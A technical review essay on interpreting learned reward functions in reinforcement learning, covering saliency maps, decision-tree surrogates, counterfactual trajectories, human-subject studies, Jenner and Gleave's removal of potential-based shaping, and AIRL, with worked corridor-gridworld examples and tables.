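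To test the maps, Michaud and colleagues deleted the score from the screen. As the maps had suggested, the Breakout model still gave 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model became much noisier. They then trained agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or the learned one, with the score visible or hidden. All the reward models had been trained with the score visible. Returns are in true game points, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

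| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The maps correctly predicted which model's outputs would change, but not how well the agents would perform. When the score was hidden, the return from the noisy Seaquest reward fell by 24%, while the return from the intact Breakout reward fell by 37%. Relative to agents trained on the true reward, the Seaquest agent did better when the signal was noisy. These results are too weak to show that noise helps, because Michaud and colleagues report one return per condition with no measure of spread. Returns also fell under the true reward, so either hiding the score made the games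 harder to learn or the runs differ a lot by chance.

This is the closest their paper comes to a test of noise. They didn't choose the amount of noise or compare different levels. The model also lost its main feature at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They mention potential shaping but never added a potential to a reward.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods "conservative" because they flag so many irrelevant changes. The Seaquest result fits that label, but the Breakout result fits it less well. In Breakout, the occlusion map looked sensible and the outputs looked right, yet the agent earned only 39% of what the true reward produced. The model may have made small errors that the agent learned to exploit, or that run may have gone badly. An auditor with only the occlusion map would have approved the reward, so "conservative" is too generous if it suggests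 that these methods err only on the side of caution.

The team also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, which are established ways to attribute a network's output to its inputs. They report that these methods performed poorly in their setting.

### What a potential would do to a saliency map

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ adds γ∇Φ(s') to its gradient with respect to s' and subtracts ∇Φ(s) from its gradient with respect to s.

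If the corridor's states are points on a line, with x the current position and x' the next, the shaping term from the earlier table is 0.9x' − x + 0.4. Its gradient is 0.9 for the next position and −1 for the current one, on every transition. The original reward is flat except at the goal, where it jumps from 0 to 1. A saliency map of the shaped reward would therefore show strong sensitivity to both positions throughout the corridor, nearly all of it from the shaping term, which does not affect the best policy.

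In CoinFlipGoal, shaping could have hidden the fault. Michaud and colleagues found the shortcut after noticing that the model was nearly insensitive to s. A shaping potential based on the distance to the goal depends on the pixels of the agent and the goal in both images, so it would have made the saliency map bright in both. The model would still have rewarded missing goals, but its map would have looked like that of a model that uses both images correctly.

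A gradient map measures steepness, so even a tiny error can dominate it if the error varies fast enough. For example, a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100x) never changes the reward by more than 0.01, which is far too little to alter the best policy in the corridor, but its slope reaches 1, as steep as the shaping term. An occlusion map compares the outputs for two inputs that lie further apart, so the same ripple could change its values by at most 0.02. This suggests that blurring should cope better with fine-grained noise, though Michaud and colleagues chose it for other reasons and did not compare the two methods on noisy rewards.

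They propose developing tools that measure difference in a way suited to rewards, and suggest the EPIC distance as a starting point. Two years later, Jenner and Gleave took a related approach, using preprocessing.

### Decision trees as stand-ins

Michaud and colleagues describe a method by Russell and Santos that fits decision trees to a given reward and then ranks the input features in two ways. The global ranking uses Gini importance, which adds up the improvement in fit from all the splits that use a feature. The local ranking uses LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. Russell and Santos claim that if the two rankings agree well, people can trust the features as explanations of the reward.

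That criterion measures whether two explanations agree. It doesn't show that either captures what matters for behaviour, and shaping can disturb both.

The corridor has eight transitions, and the tree's only features are the current and the next position. The tree can reproduce the original reward with a single split on whether the next position is 4, so all the importance goes to the next position. After shaping, the eight transitions have eight different rewards, so an exact tree needs seven splits. If each split is chosen to improve the fit the most, the current position receives 24% of the importance. Shaping makes the tree much harder to read, although the optimal policy stays the same.

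The agreement between the rankings may change too. In the shaped corridor, the global ranking puts the next position first. A local linear fit away from the goal would give the next position a weight of 0.9 and the current position a weight of −1, so it would rank the current position first. The two rankings then disagree, and by the criterion of Russell and Santos the explanation would have become less trustworthy. (The details of the local fit could alter this, since it depends on which nearby inputs the algorithm samples.)

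Trees handle small irregular errors better, because a limit on their size keeps them from fitting variation that contributes little to the fit overall. But a harmful error may also contribute little. Suppose the unshaped corridor has the error of 0.2 on the step from 1 to 2, which makes an optimal agent shuttle back and forth forever. The tree with one split still accounts for 96% of the variance in the rewards. A reader of that tree would see only a reward for reaching the goal and would have no reason to suspect that the remaining 4% determines what the agent does. Omissions of this kind led Michaud and colleagues to distrust simplified models.

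### Counterfactual trajectories and a neural network in place of a reader

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert tested their pairs of trajectories on a reward learned by AIRL, so their experiment involves the ambiguity that Michaud and colleagues avoided by using regression. A small gridworld represents a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The ground-truth reward is 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step the agent uses the extinguisher, and each run lasts 75 steps. An expert trained on this reward supplied 1,000 demonstrations.

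Wehner and colleagues rate each pair of an original and an alternative stretch of behaviour on six criteria and combine the ratings in a weighted sum to get a quality value. The two stretches should receive different average rewards (which they call validity) but otherwise be similar. They should also be short, start in a state where the choice of action matters, and differ from the pairs the reader has already seen. The alternative should be something an agent trained on the reward might plausibly do.

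They compared three ways to generate the pairs. A tree search that tries many continuations reached an average quality of 1.44 and took about 15 seconds per pair. A simpler algorithm, which deviates from the original for a few steps and then follows the agent's policy, reached 1.32 in about 5 seconds. Random alternatives reached 1.1 in a fraction of a second. The tree search's pairs were very short, averaging under three steps.

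A pair can have a high quality value without teaching a reader anything, so Wehner and colleagues also trained a neural network to stand in for the reader. They gave it 800 pairs, with each stretch of behaviour summarised in 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher. The network learned to predict the average reward of a stretch and the difference between the two stretches in a pair. The score is the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the learned reward's actual averages on new pairs.

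The network learned most from pairs from the tree search, significantly less from pairs from the simpler algorithm, and much less again from random pairs. No correlation between the predictions and the rewards exceeded 0.60, so a linear relation accounts for at most 36% of the variance in the rewards. The weight on validity correlated more strongly with the score than the weight on any other criterion.

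Wehner and colleagues offer several explanations for the ceiling: too few training pairs, information lost in the 46 features, and situations the pairs did not cover. They also describe the learned reward as noisy, since it often gave different rewards to apparently similar situations. If unpredictable noise were the only cause, it would have to make up at least 64% of the variance. But they did not measure or vary the noise, or repeat the test on the ground-truth reward, which would have shown how well the network does without that noise.

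Some of what looked like noise may also have been shaping. Demonstrations don't determine the potential, and a learned potential need not be smooth. An irregular potential gives similar situations different rewards without changing the optimal policy. The test of Wehner and colleagues can't distinguish this from an error that does change the policy.

They chose the Pearson correlation because it is unaffected by multiplying all values by a positive number or adding a constant. They justify this with the paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on policy invariance, but that paper's central result is about potentials, which do affect the correlation. The table below shows how much difference this makes in the corridor. It lists all eight two-step paths from state 2, with their average rewards under three equivalent rewards. The potential is minus the distance to the goal in the third column and plus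 the distance in the fourth.

| Path | Original | Shaped with −distance | Shaped with +distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 → 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 → 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 → 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 → 2 → 2 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 → 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 2 → 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 → 3 → 3 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 0.50 | 1.55 | −0.55 |
| Correlation with the original | 1 | 0.83 | −0.36 |

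All three rewards have the same optimal policies, but a reader who understood the task perfectly and predicted the averages in the second column would score 1 on the unshaped reward, 0.83 on the reward shaped with one potential, and −0.36 on the reward shaped with the other.

In the actual experiment, the network would train on the shaped rewards, so its score could also go up. Suppose someone adds a potential of minus 100 for each person still in danger. Every rescue then earns roughly an extra 100, which far outweighs the rest of the reward. The number of people saved and the length of the stretch are both among the 46 features, so the network could predict the new averages almost perfectly. Its score would approach 1 even though it would have learned nothing more about what the agent will do.

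Shaping affects the predicted differences within a pair less, because both stretches start in the same state. The tree search and the simpler algorithm also give them the same length. With a discount factor of 0.999, shaping then changes the difference in average reward by almost exactly the gap in potential between the two final states, divided by the number of steps. The stretches are only about three steps long, so the division doesn't shrink the gap much. Requiring the same final state as well would remove this gap, but such pairs couldn't show what happens when the agent ends up in a different state.

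Shaping would also affect which pairs the reader sees. In the original corridor, every two-step path from state 1 has an average reward of 0, so no pair has any validity. In the shaped corridor, a search for large gaps would select 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 → 2 → 1, the pair behind the earlier false alarm. The search would also pick out unusually large errors from noise, because they create large gaps. This could help an auditor find errors in the reward sooner. The score doesn't capture this benefit, because it measures how predictable the reward is on average. It also compares the network's predictions only with the learned reward, so it doesn't measure whether a reader would notice where that reward differs from the ground truth.

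*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, describes a loop in which a person studies the explanations, spots a disagreement with her own values and gives new demonstrations to correct it. If the learned reward differs from her values only by a potential-based shaping term, further demonstrations in the same environment can't correct the difference. A false alarm of this kind could lead her to repeat the loop many times without result.

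Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one learned reward in one environment, and that a neural network learns differently from a person. They suggest a study with human participants as the next step.

### Experiments with people

Researchers had already asked people to interpret an agent's rewards, although in simpler settings. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 non-experts among four conditions: a control, saliency maps, reward bars, and both. Reward bars show how much of each type of future reward the agent expects from each action. Only the two explanations together improved participants' understanding significantly over the control.

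These explanations concern a trained agent in a simple strategy game. The measure of understanding included both predictions of the agent's next action and a written description of how it makes decisions. Adding a potential would not change an optimal agent's actions or the correct predictions, but it would change how the bars look. In state 1 of the corridor, the expected return is 0.81 for stepping forward and 0.73 for waiting a step first. With shaping, the values are 3.81 and 3.73. The gap is the same, but it is now about 2% of the bar's height instead of 10%, so a viewer might well overlook it.

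Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned a broader comparison and described how to measure understanding. They considered only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and sorted explanations into two families. One family shows all the features and weights, a subset of them, or more abstract concepts that combine them. The other shows behaviour, through example trajectories, summaries of what the agent does in important states, or a breakdown of each action's value, as in the reward bars.

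They propose four measures:

- In free response, participants describe in their own words which features the robot uses and how important each is. The score is the overlap between their answer and the truth, counting both features and pairwise rankings of weights, divided by everything that appears in either.
- Feature sub-selection uses the same formula, but participants choose features from a list and assign weights to them.
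- Preference elicitation is the share of questions in which participants correctly pick the best of several trajectories.
- Best demonstration asks participants to show the behaviour they think is optimal. The score is 1 minus the reward they lose relative to the optimal trajectory, as a fraction of the optimal trajectory's reward.

The two feature-based scores depend on shaping. A participant who says that the corridor rewards only arrival at the goal scores 1 on the original reward. The shaped reward, leaving aside its constant, has three features: arrival with weight 1, next position with weight 0.9 and current position with weight −1. The participant has named one of six items (three features and three pairwise rankings), so her score falls to 1/6, even though she still understands perfectly what the agent will do.

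Preference elicitation is safe if the trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of an episode, but with shorter clips the correct answers can change.

Best demonstration looks as if it should be immune, since shaping preserves the difference in return between any two complete trajectories from the same start. But the formula divides this difference by the optimal return, which shaping does change. These are the scores of three demonstrations from state 1, calculated with discounted returns and the same two potentials as before:

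| Demonstration | Original | Shaped with −distance | Shaped with +distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step, then walk | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0.79 | 1.37 |

With the first potential, a participant who never moves gets a fairly high score of 0.79. With the second, the optimal return is negative, and the worst of the three demonstrations gets the highest score. An easy fix is to divide by the difference between the optimal return and the return of a fixed poor trajectory from the same start, since shaping leaves that difference unchanged.

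These measures can also fail to show whether someone understands the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose the unshaped corridor has the harmful error of 0.2 on its first step, and a participant knows only about the reward for arrival. The reward now has two features and one ranking, so her feature-based score is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 with the harmless error of 0.1, so the score doesn't distinguish the two errors. When asked for the best demonstration, she walks to the goal, which earns 1.01, while the optimal shuttling earns 1.05. She therefore scores 0.96, although she has not noticed that an optimal agent will never reach the goal. Her score is almost perfect because her mistake loses very little reward under the faulty reward function.

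*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), by the same two researchers, found that participants understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features rose. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, although full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions helped understanding more than every other approach except direct information, and in complex settings they were associated with a lower workload.

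The two approaches that did best both present features. This doesn't quite match the 2021 proposal, in which Sanneman and Shah expected explanations through behaviour to do better than explanations through features once rewards became complex. The result may depend on the linear rewards, whose features people can name and understand. A neural network that scores images has no short list of weights to display, so the study's most successful explanation isn't available for it.

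In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) examined how the four measures relate to one another. A factor analysis of human participants' responses found two components. Feature alignment is how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. Almost by definition, shaping affects feature alignment but not policy alignment, because it changes the features and weights but not the optimal behaviour. A combined score that weights both equally, as the 2021 proposal suggested, would therefore count a harmless potential as a loss of understanding.

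The experiments in the thesis varied the number of features in the reward, the number of tasks a participant had to do at once and the number of agents. They did not compare equivalent versions of one reward or add noise to it, so their evidence about shaping is indirect. Participants worked harder and understood less when the reward had more features, and the potential in the corridor turns a reward with one feature into a reward with three. If that finding carries over to features that a potential adds, people should find a shaped reward harder to understand even when they have complete and accurate information about it. That would be a reason to simplify the reward before showing it to them.

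## Removing shaping from hand-designed rewards

Adding a potential to a reward can greatly change its gradient map or decision tree without changing the best policy, so it makes sense to remove the potential before using either. Jenner and Gleave built their preprocessing method to do this. They first tested it on rewards they had written and shaped themselves, so they knew what it should find.

### From a given reward to a readable one

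The method has four steps:

1. Decide which rewards count as equivalent to the given reward r.
2. Choose a cost J, a number that is low when a reward is easy to read.
3. Search the equivalent rewards for the one with the lowest cost.
4. Plot that reward, or pass it to another interpretability tool.

In the first step, Jenner and Gleave allow only potential shaping. They note that a reward meant for a single environment could also undergo S'-redistribution, but they want the result to hold under any dynamics. They leave out positive rescaling because their plots can show rewards of any size. Rescaling would also have let the search shrink the reward towards zero, since scaling the reward down lowers every cost function they use.

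The third step is an ordinary optimisation problem. The potential is a function Φ_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and each setting of θ gives one equivalent reward:

r_θ(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ_θ(s') − Φ_θ(s).

In a gridworld, θ is a table with one number per cell. In larger environments, Φ_θ is a small neural network. Each step of the search draws some transitions, computes the cost of r_θ on them, and changes θ slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.

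In the shaped corridor, the rewards are 0.3 for standing still in state 1, 1.2 for stepping from 1 to 2, and −0.7 for stepping back. Raising the potential of state 1 by a small amount ε brings these three rewards closer to zero by 0.1ε, ε and 0.9ε, respectively. If the search minimizes the sum of the rewards' absolute values, it therefore raises that potential, because doing so lowers the sum by 2ε.

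The reward r can be a black box. Changing θ changes only the potential terms, and r contributes a fixed number to each transition, so the search uses the values of r but not its gradient or code. It works the same way whether r is a neural network, a table or a hand-written program, and whatever data r came from. However, the cost and the potential must be differentiable.

### Four costs that stand for readability

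Jenner and Gleave use two properties, sparsity and smoothness, either of which makes a reward readable. A sparse reward is zero on most transitions, so a reader can concentrate on the exceptions. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. No formula captures everything that makes a reward readable, and a reward can be readable without either property, so they recommend optimising several cost functions separately and letting the reader choose among the results.

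Each of the two properties has two versions of the cost. All four costs are averages over a coverage distribution, which in the gridworld is uniform over all possible transitions. Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two consecutive transitions.

| Cost | Quantity averaged |
|---|---|
| L1 sparsity | \|r\| |
| Logarithmic sparsity | log(1 + \|r\|) |
| L1 smoothness | \|r₁ − r₂\| |
| Logarithmic smoothness | log(1 + \|r₁ − r₂\|) |

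The logarithmic version favours a few large rewards over many small ones more strongly than the L1 version does. Under the L1 version, cutting a reward from 0.1 to 0 lowers the objective as much as cutting one from 2.1 to 2.0. With natural logarithms, the first cut lowers it by 0.095 and the second by only 0.033. Both versions differ from minimising the L2 norm, which tends to spread a reward thinly over many transitions. Jenner and colleagues characterised the representative with the smallest L2 norm.

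The most direct measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero rewards, often called the L0 norm. Jenner and Gleave give two reasons for not using it. Gradient descent can't minimise this count, because it doesn't change until a reward reaches exactly zero. Learned rewards also contain noise, so they are usually not equivalent to any sparse reward, even if the ground truth is sparse.

In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues treat sparseness as a proxy for interpretability and limit the number of states that may carry a non-zero reward. A greedy algorithm adds these states one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the reward most informative for a learning agent. They can use a count because they are designing a new reward for a task whose true reward, dynamics and optimal policies they already know, and they guarantee optimal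 behaviour only in that task. A person inspecting an unfamiliar reward model may know the dynamics, but not the true reward or the optimal policies.

### Results on the 10×10 grid

The main test used two hand-designed rewards on a 10×10 grid. The Goal reward is 1 on a square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. The Path reward favours a particular diagonal route to the goal, so it isn't sparse.

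Jenner and Gleave preprocessed each reward unshaped and with three kinds of shaping. For Goal, the three potentials were the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random numbers. One of the distance potentials rewards each step towards the goal, and the other penalises it. Every heatmap shows the whole reward, with a circle in each cell for staying put and four triangles for the moves out of it.

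Preprocessing left the plain Goal reward largely unchanged, which is a useful check that the method doesn't scramble readable rewards. The method recovered something close to the original from all three shaped versions, including the one with random shaping, which Jenner and Gleave call particularly confusing.

Path was a harder test because its original reward has a fairly high L1 cost, so optimizing for sparsity might have produced a quite different reward. But the shaped versions have even higher L1 costs, and preprocessing recovered a reward similar to the original from each of them.

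The choice of cost function made little difference. L1 sparsity and logarithmic smoothness did slightly better than the other two. On Path, logarithmic sparsity gave a somewhat less symmetric picture than L1 sparsity.

A plain reward and its three shaped versions have the same set of equivalent rewards, so the lowest-cost reward in that set is the same for all four. When the potential has one number per cell, the L1 costs are convex in the potential, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. If the four results under an L1 cost differ, either the search stopped early or several rewards tie for the lowest cost. If the results agree with one another but differ from the original reward, the original didn't have the lowest cost.

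### When the cheapest reward is not the sparse one

The costs can be worked out by hand for the four-state corridor, which is smaller than any environment Jenner and Gleave tried their method on. The table gives these costs after different potentials are added to the original corridor reward. The sparsity costs are totals over the eight transitions, and the smoothness cost is the total over all 19 two-step paths. Using totals instead of averages doesn't change how the potentials rank on each cost.

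| Potential of states 1, 2, 3 | Non-zero rewards | L1 sparsity | Logarithmic sparsity | L1 smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (original) | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| −3, −2, −1 (shaped) | 8 | 6.4 | 4.29 | 18.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| 10/9, 10/9, 10/9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |

Both sparsity costs are correctly much higher for the shaped reward than for the original, but the original doesn't have the lowest L1 cost. A potential of 1 in every non-terminal state cancels the reward for arriving and puts −0.1 on each of the other seven transitions. The L1 cost is then 0.7, compared with 1 for the original, even though the new table has seven non-zero entries and the original has one.

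Using the states' optimal values (0.81, 0.9 and 1) as the potential gives an L1 cost of 0.63, the lowest that any potential can reach on the corridor. The result is the disguised reward from the theory section, in which every step towards the goal earns 0. A perfect search for the lowest cost would therefore replace the original shaping there with another kind.

The disguised version also has the lower logarithmic cost, but this result is less decisive. The original is a local minimum of this cost, so a search that starts there stays there, while one that starts from the shaped reward may end at either version. The ranking also depends on the units. If the reward for arriving were 10 instead of 1, the logarithmic cost would be 2.40 for the original and 3.99 for the disguised version, reversing the order. The L1 cost ranks rewards in the same order whatever the units. With the logarithmic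 cost, units can determine what a reader sees even though they have no effect on behaviour, which is a bit uncomfortable.

Larger environments and lower discount factors make this failure less likely. Where arrival ends the episode, a constant potential of 1 removes a reward of 1 from each transition into the goal and costs 1 − γ on every other transition. This lowers the L1 cost if

(number of other transitions) × (1 − γ) < (number of transitions into the goal).

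In the corridor, 7 × 0.1 is less than 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the product would be 1.4, and the original reward would have the lowest objective value of all the equivalent rewards. Lengthening the corridor to five steps from the goal would have the same effect with γ still at 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the corridor would need 42 steps.

A 10×10 grid with the goal in a corner has two transitions into the goal and 455 others. With γ at 0.99, 455(1 − γ) is 4.55, which is greater than 2, so neither the constant potential nor any other improves on the original reward. Once γ exceeds roughly 0.995, the sparse reward is no longer optimal, so a discount factor of 0.999, which some experiments use, would be too high for this grid. Jenner and Gleave don't state the discount factor they used.

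If the agent can stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, the constant potential doesn't cause a problem. The goal's potential can then rise with those of the other states, so the reward for entering the goal falls by only 1 − γ, while the penalty rises across the rest of the grid.

The smoothness cost has a stranger problem, which the last row of the table shows. Every transition in the corridor earns −1/9, including the step into the goal. This reward is perfectly smooth, and it still specifies the right task, because an agent that loses reward on every step will take the shortest route to the goal. But its heatmap is a single colour, so a reader can't see where the goal is. Changing the corridor's size or lowering the discount factor doesn't help, because some potential turns the whole reward into a constant −(1 − γ)/γ whenever reaching the goal ends the episode and the only reward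 is 1 for reaching it.

Jenner and Gleave's smoothed Goal rewards did resemble the original, so presumably either the agent in their grid could continue after reaching the goal, or the search did not find the reward that minimizes its objective.

### Mountain car

The second environment was mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Position and speed are continuous, so a heatmap can't show all of the infinitely many transitions. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time as an expert drove the car for five consecutive episodes.

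The experiments again used the ground-truth reward in its plain form and in three shaped versions, which Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), labels linear, negative linear and random. With the logarithmic costs, preprocessing recovered the ground truth exactly, up to a constant shift, from both linear versions. It made the randomly shaped reward much simpler but did not fully recover the original. The L1 costs worked reasonably well on the whole, though apparently less well than the logarithmic costs on the random shaping.

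The exact recoveries may be partly due to the choice of potential. Jenner and Gleave mostly used small neural networks as potentials, but sometimes used a linear potential because that was enough to find a simple reward. If they did so for the linearly shaped rewards, they were searching a small family of potentials that was sure to contain the answer. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar reward wouldn't know which family to pick.

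If the car ends the episode by reaching the top, the terminal potential of zero compensates for the constant shift on the last step. A reader who overlooks that step could think the car earns a bonus for every step of driving, when it is penalized for every step of delay.

The choice of coverage distribution is a more serious weakness. In mountain car, the search minimised the cost over the expert's transitions, which are also the ones plotted. In the corridor, the expert walks 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. Potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 make all three rewards on this walk zero, so the sparsity and smoothness costs are also zero. If the reward for arriving were −1 instead of 1, potentials of −0.81, −0.9 and −1 would have the same effect. The two plots would be identical, although one reward encourages the agent to reach the goal and the other encourages it to stay away.

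If a trajectory never visits the same state twice, shaping can reduce every reward on it to zero, whatever the reward function. The potential of each state only has to equal the discounted sum of the rewards still to come on that trajectory. An expert in mountain car never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so a flexible enough potential could make the plot of any reward function blank. The plots in the paper aren't blank, so the potentials must have been too simple to represent this solution or the searches too short to find it, and a better optimiser could make the method worse.

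A wider coverage distribution fixes the problem in the corridor. The two opposite rewards differ once the plot includes the transition 1 → 1, where standing still earns −0.081 under the correct reward and 0.081 under the reversed one. Including random or deliberately poor driving would probably help in mountain car too, since a potential can't make every action from the same state look equally good when some are worse than others. The uniform distribution on the grid already includes poor actions, so the grid results are more convincing than the mountain car results.

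### Success judged by eye

Jenner and Gleave preprocessed two grid rewards and one mountain car reward, each in four versions and under four cost functions, which produced 48 preprocessed rewards. They judged these by looking at the plots. They report no scores and did not ask anyone else to read the plots.

Judging the heatmaps by eye is probably good enough in the most extreme case, where random shaping turns a heatmap into a patchwork and preprocessing turns it back into a single bright corner. But smaller differences also matter, and they are hard to see. The heatmaps in Gleave's thesis use a colour scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, a penalty of 0.01 on each of several hundred transitions looks like zero, although in total it can outweigh the reward at the goal. A reader therefore can't tell from the plots whether the method found the sparse reward or a dense one with very small entries.

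Quantitative results would have been easy to produce because the ground truth was known. They could include the average difference between the preprocessed reward and the original, or the share of transitions whose reward is within some small distance of zero. Comparing the final L1 cost across the four versions of a reward would show how well the search had worked, since the lowest possible cost is the same for all four. This comparison doesn't require a ground truth, so it would also work for learned rewards.

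The larger gap is that Jenner and Gleave didn't test whether other people could read the heatmaps. They knew the original rewards and the shaping before they looked at any results, so they could recognise a diagonal path that somebody else might miss. The claim that preprocessed rewards are easier to understand is about people who don't know the answer. A test would show some participants the shaped heatmap and others the preprocessed one, then ask them to draw the route an optimal agent would take or to find a fault planted in the reward. I expect participants would do better with the preprocessed heatmap on these grids, but nobody has reported how much better.

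### The missing test with noise

Jenner and Gleave list noise among their additions to the hand-designed rewards, but the paper and Gleave's thesis plot only plain and shaped versions of these rewards, and neither describes a result for a noisy one. Their evidence on hand-designed rewards therefore covers only shaping. Their code is public, and adding random numbers to a table of rewards would take little work.

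The potential that minimizes the L1 cost generally sets one noisy transition to exactly zero for each of its free parameters. In such a test, with independent noise on all 460 possible transitions of the 10×10 grid, preprocessing would leave 100 at zero and 360 non-zero. If the noise is weak, the goal should still stand out. If the noise is as strong as the goal reward, preprocessing can't do much to reveal it.

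A single isolated error is easier to handle. If the grid is large enough that the sparse reward has the smallest L1 norm, the L1 search should remove the shaping and leave an error of 0.2 in place, clearly visible on an otherwise empty heatmap. This would be a real success, because the shaping would have hidden the error in the original plot.

The corridor is too small for that. The table shows the cheapest equivalent rewards under the L1 cost, for the correct reward and for the reward with the harmful error of 0.2 on the step from 1 to 2. (The faulty reward has several equally cheap versions, which differ by at most 0.01 on any transition.)

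| Transition | Correct reward, preprocessed | Faulty reward, preprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | −0.081 | −0.10 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 → 1 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 2 → 2 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 3 → 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 0 |

Preprocessing has shrunk the error on the first step from 0.2 to 0.01, which would be invisible on a colour scale from −1 to 1. The clearest remaining sign of the fault is that the penalty for stepping back from state 2 has disappeared. A reader with only the faulty column would have to notice that stepping back has no penalty, and then work out that an agent can collect the 0.01 again on every round trip.

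## Applying the same method to learned rewards

Every shaped reward in the last section had a simple equivalent, because Jenner and Gleave made each one by adding a potential to a simple reward. A learned reward may have no simple equivalent, so Jenner and Gleave ran the same search on rewards that AIRL had learned from demonstrations and on rewards learned from preferences. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and preferences, so the ground truth was available and the data contained no human mistakes.

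### How AIRL separates a reward from its shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL. It trains two things in alternation. One is an agent with a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert and not from the agent:

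D(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s')) / [exp(f(s, a, s')) + π(a|s)].

Training adjusts the function f so that the discriminator classifies transitions as well as possible. The agent then learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). So f is used as the reward, and the −log π(a|s) term gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour.

If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves exactly like the expert and D is ½ everywhere. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. If an expert in state 2 of the corridor steps forward 80% of the time and back 10% of the time, f is −0.22 for stepping forward and −2.3 for stepping back. These values describe how the expert acts, and a reader can't easily tell from them that the goal is in state 4.

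If the expert fits the maximum causal entropy model, these logarithms are closely related to the true reward r. In a deterministic environment,

f*(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s),

where V* is the optimal value of a state, including the bonus for varied behaviour. This is the true reward with V* as a shaping potential. The disguised corridor reward, in which every step towards the goal earns 0, has the same form with ordinary optimal values. So the shaping in an AIRL reward is what successful training produces, not a sign that training went wrong.

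Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s') = g + γh(s') − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. However, if g can depend on the action and the next state, it could contain all the shaping while h stayed at zero. To prevent this, g is made to depend only on the current state.

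### When the separation is guaranteed

With this restriction, Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and that h equals V* plus a constant. The proof needs four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- Training reaches the optimal f.
- The states are all linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links also counts.

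The linking condition fails, for example, in a grid where the agent has to move at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. With γ at 0.9, a potential of 1 on white cells and −1 on black cells adds −1.9 to every step from a white cell and +1.9 to every step from a black one. These amounts depend only on the current state, so g could contain them. This can't happen if the agent is allowed to stay put, as it is in Jenner and Gleave's grid.

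Fu and colleagues tested the idea in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward depended on state and action learned a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed new policies for both rewards. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the shaped one did little better than random behaviour. The transition matrices were drawn at random, so the method probably worked in these environments without the deterministic dynamics that the proof assumes.

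The failure of the shaped reward is consistent with the theorem that potential shaping is safe under any dynamics, because that theorem requires the reward to take the next state as an input. A shaped reward that depends only on the state and the action has to encode the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. Action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. An equivalent reward in this environment gives +1 for action a in S and −1 for action b. If the actions are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the second reward still chooses a for the +1 and visits B every time.

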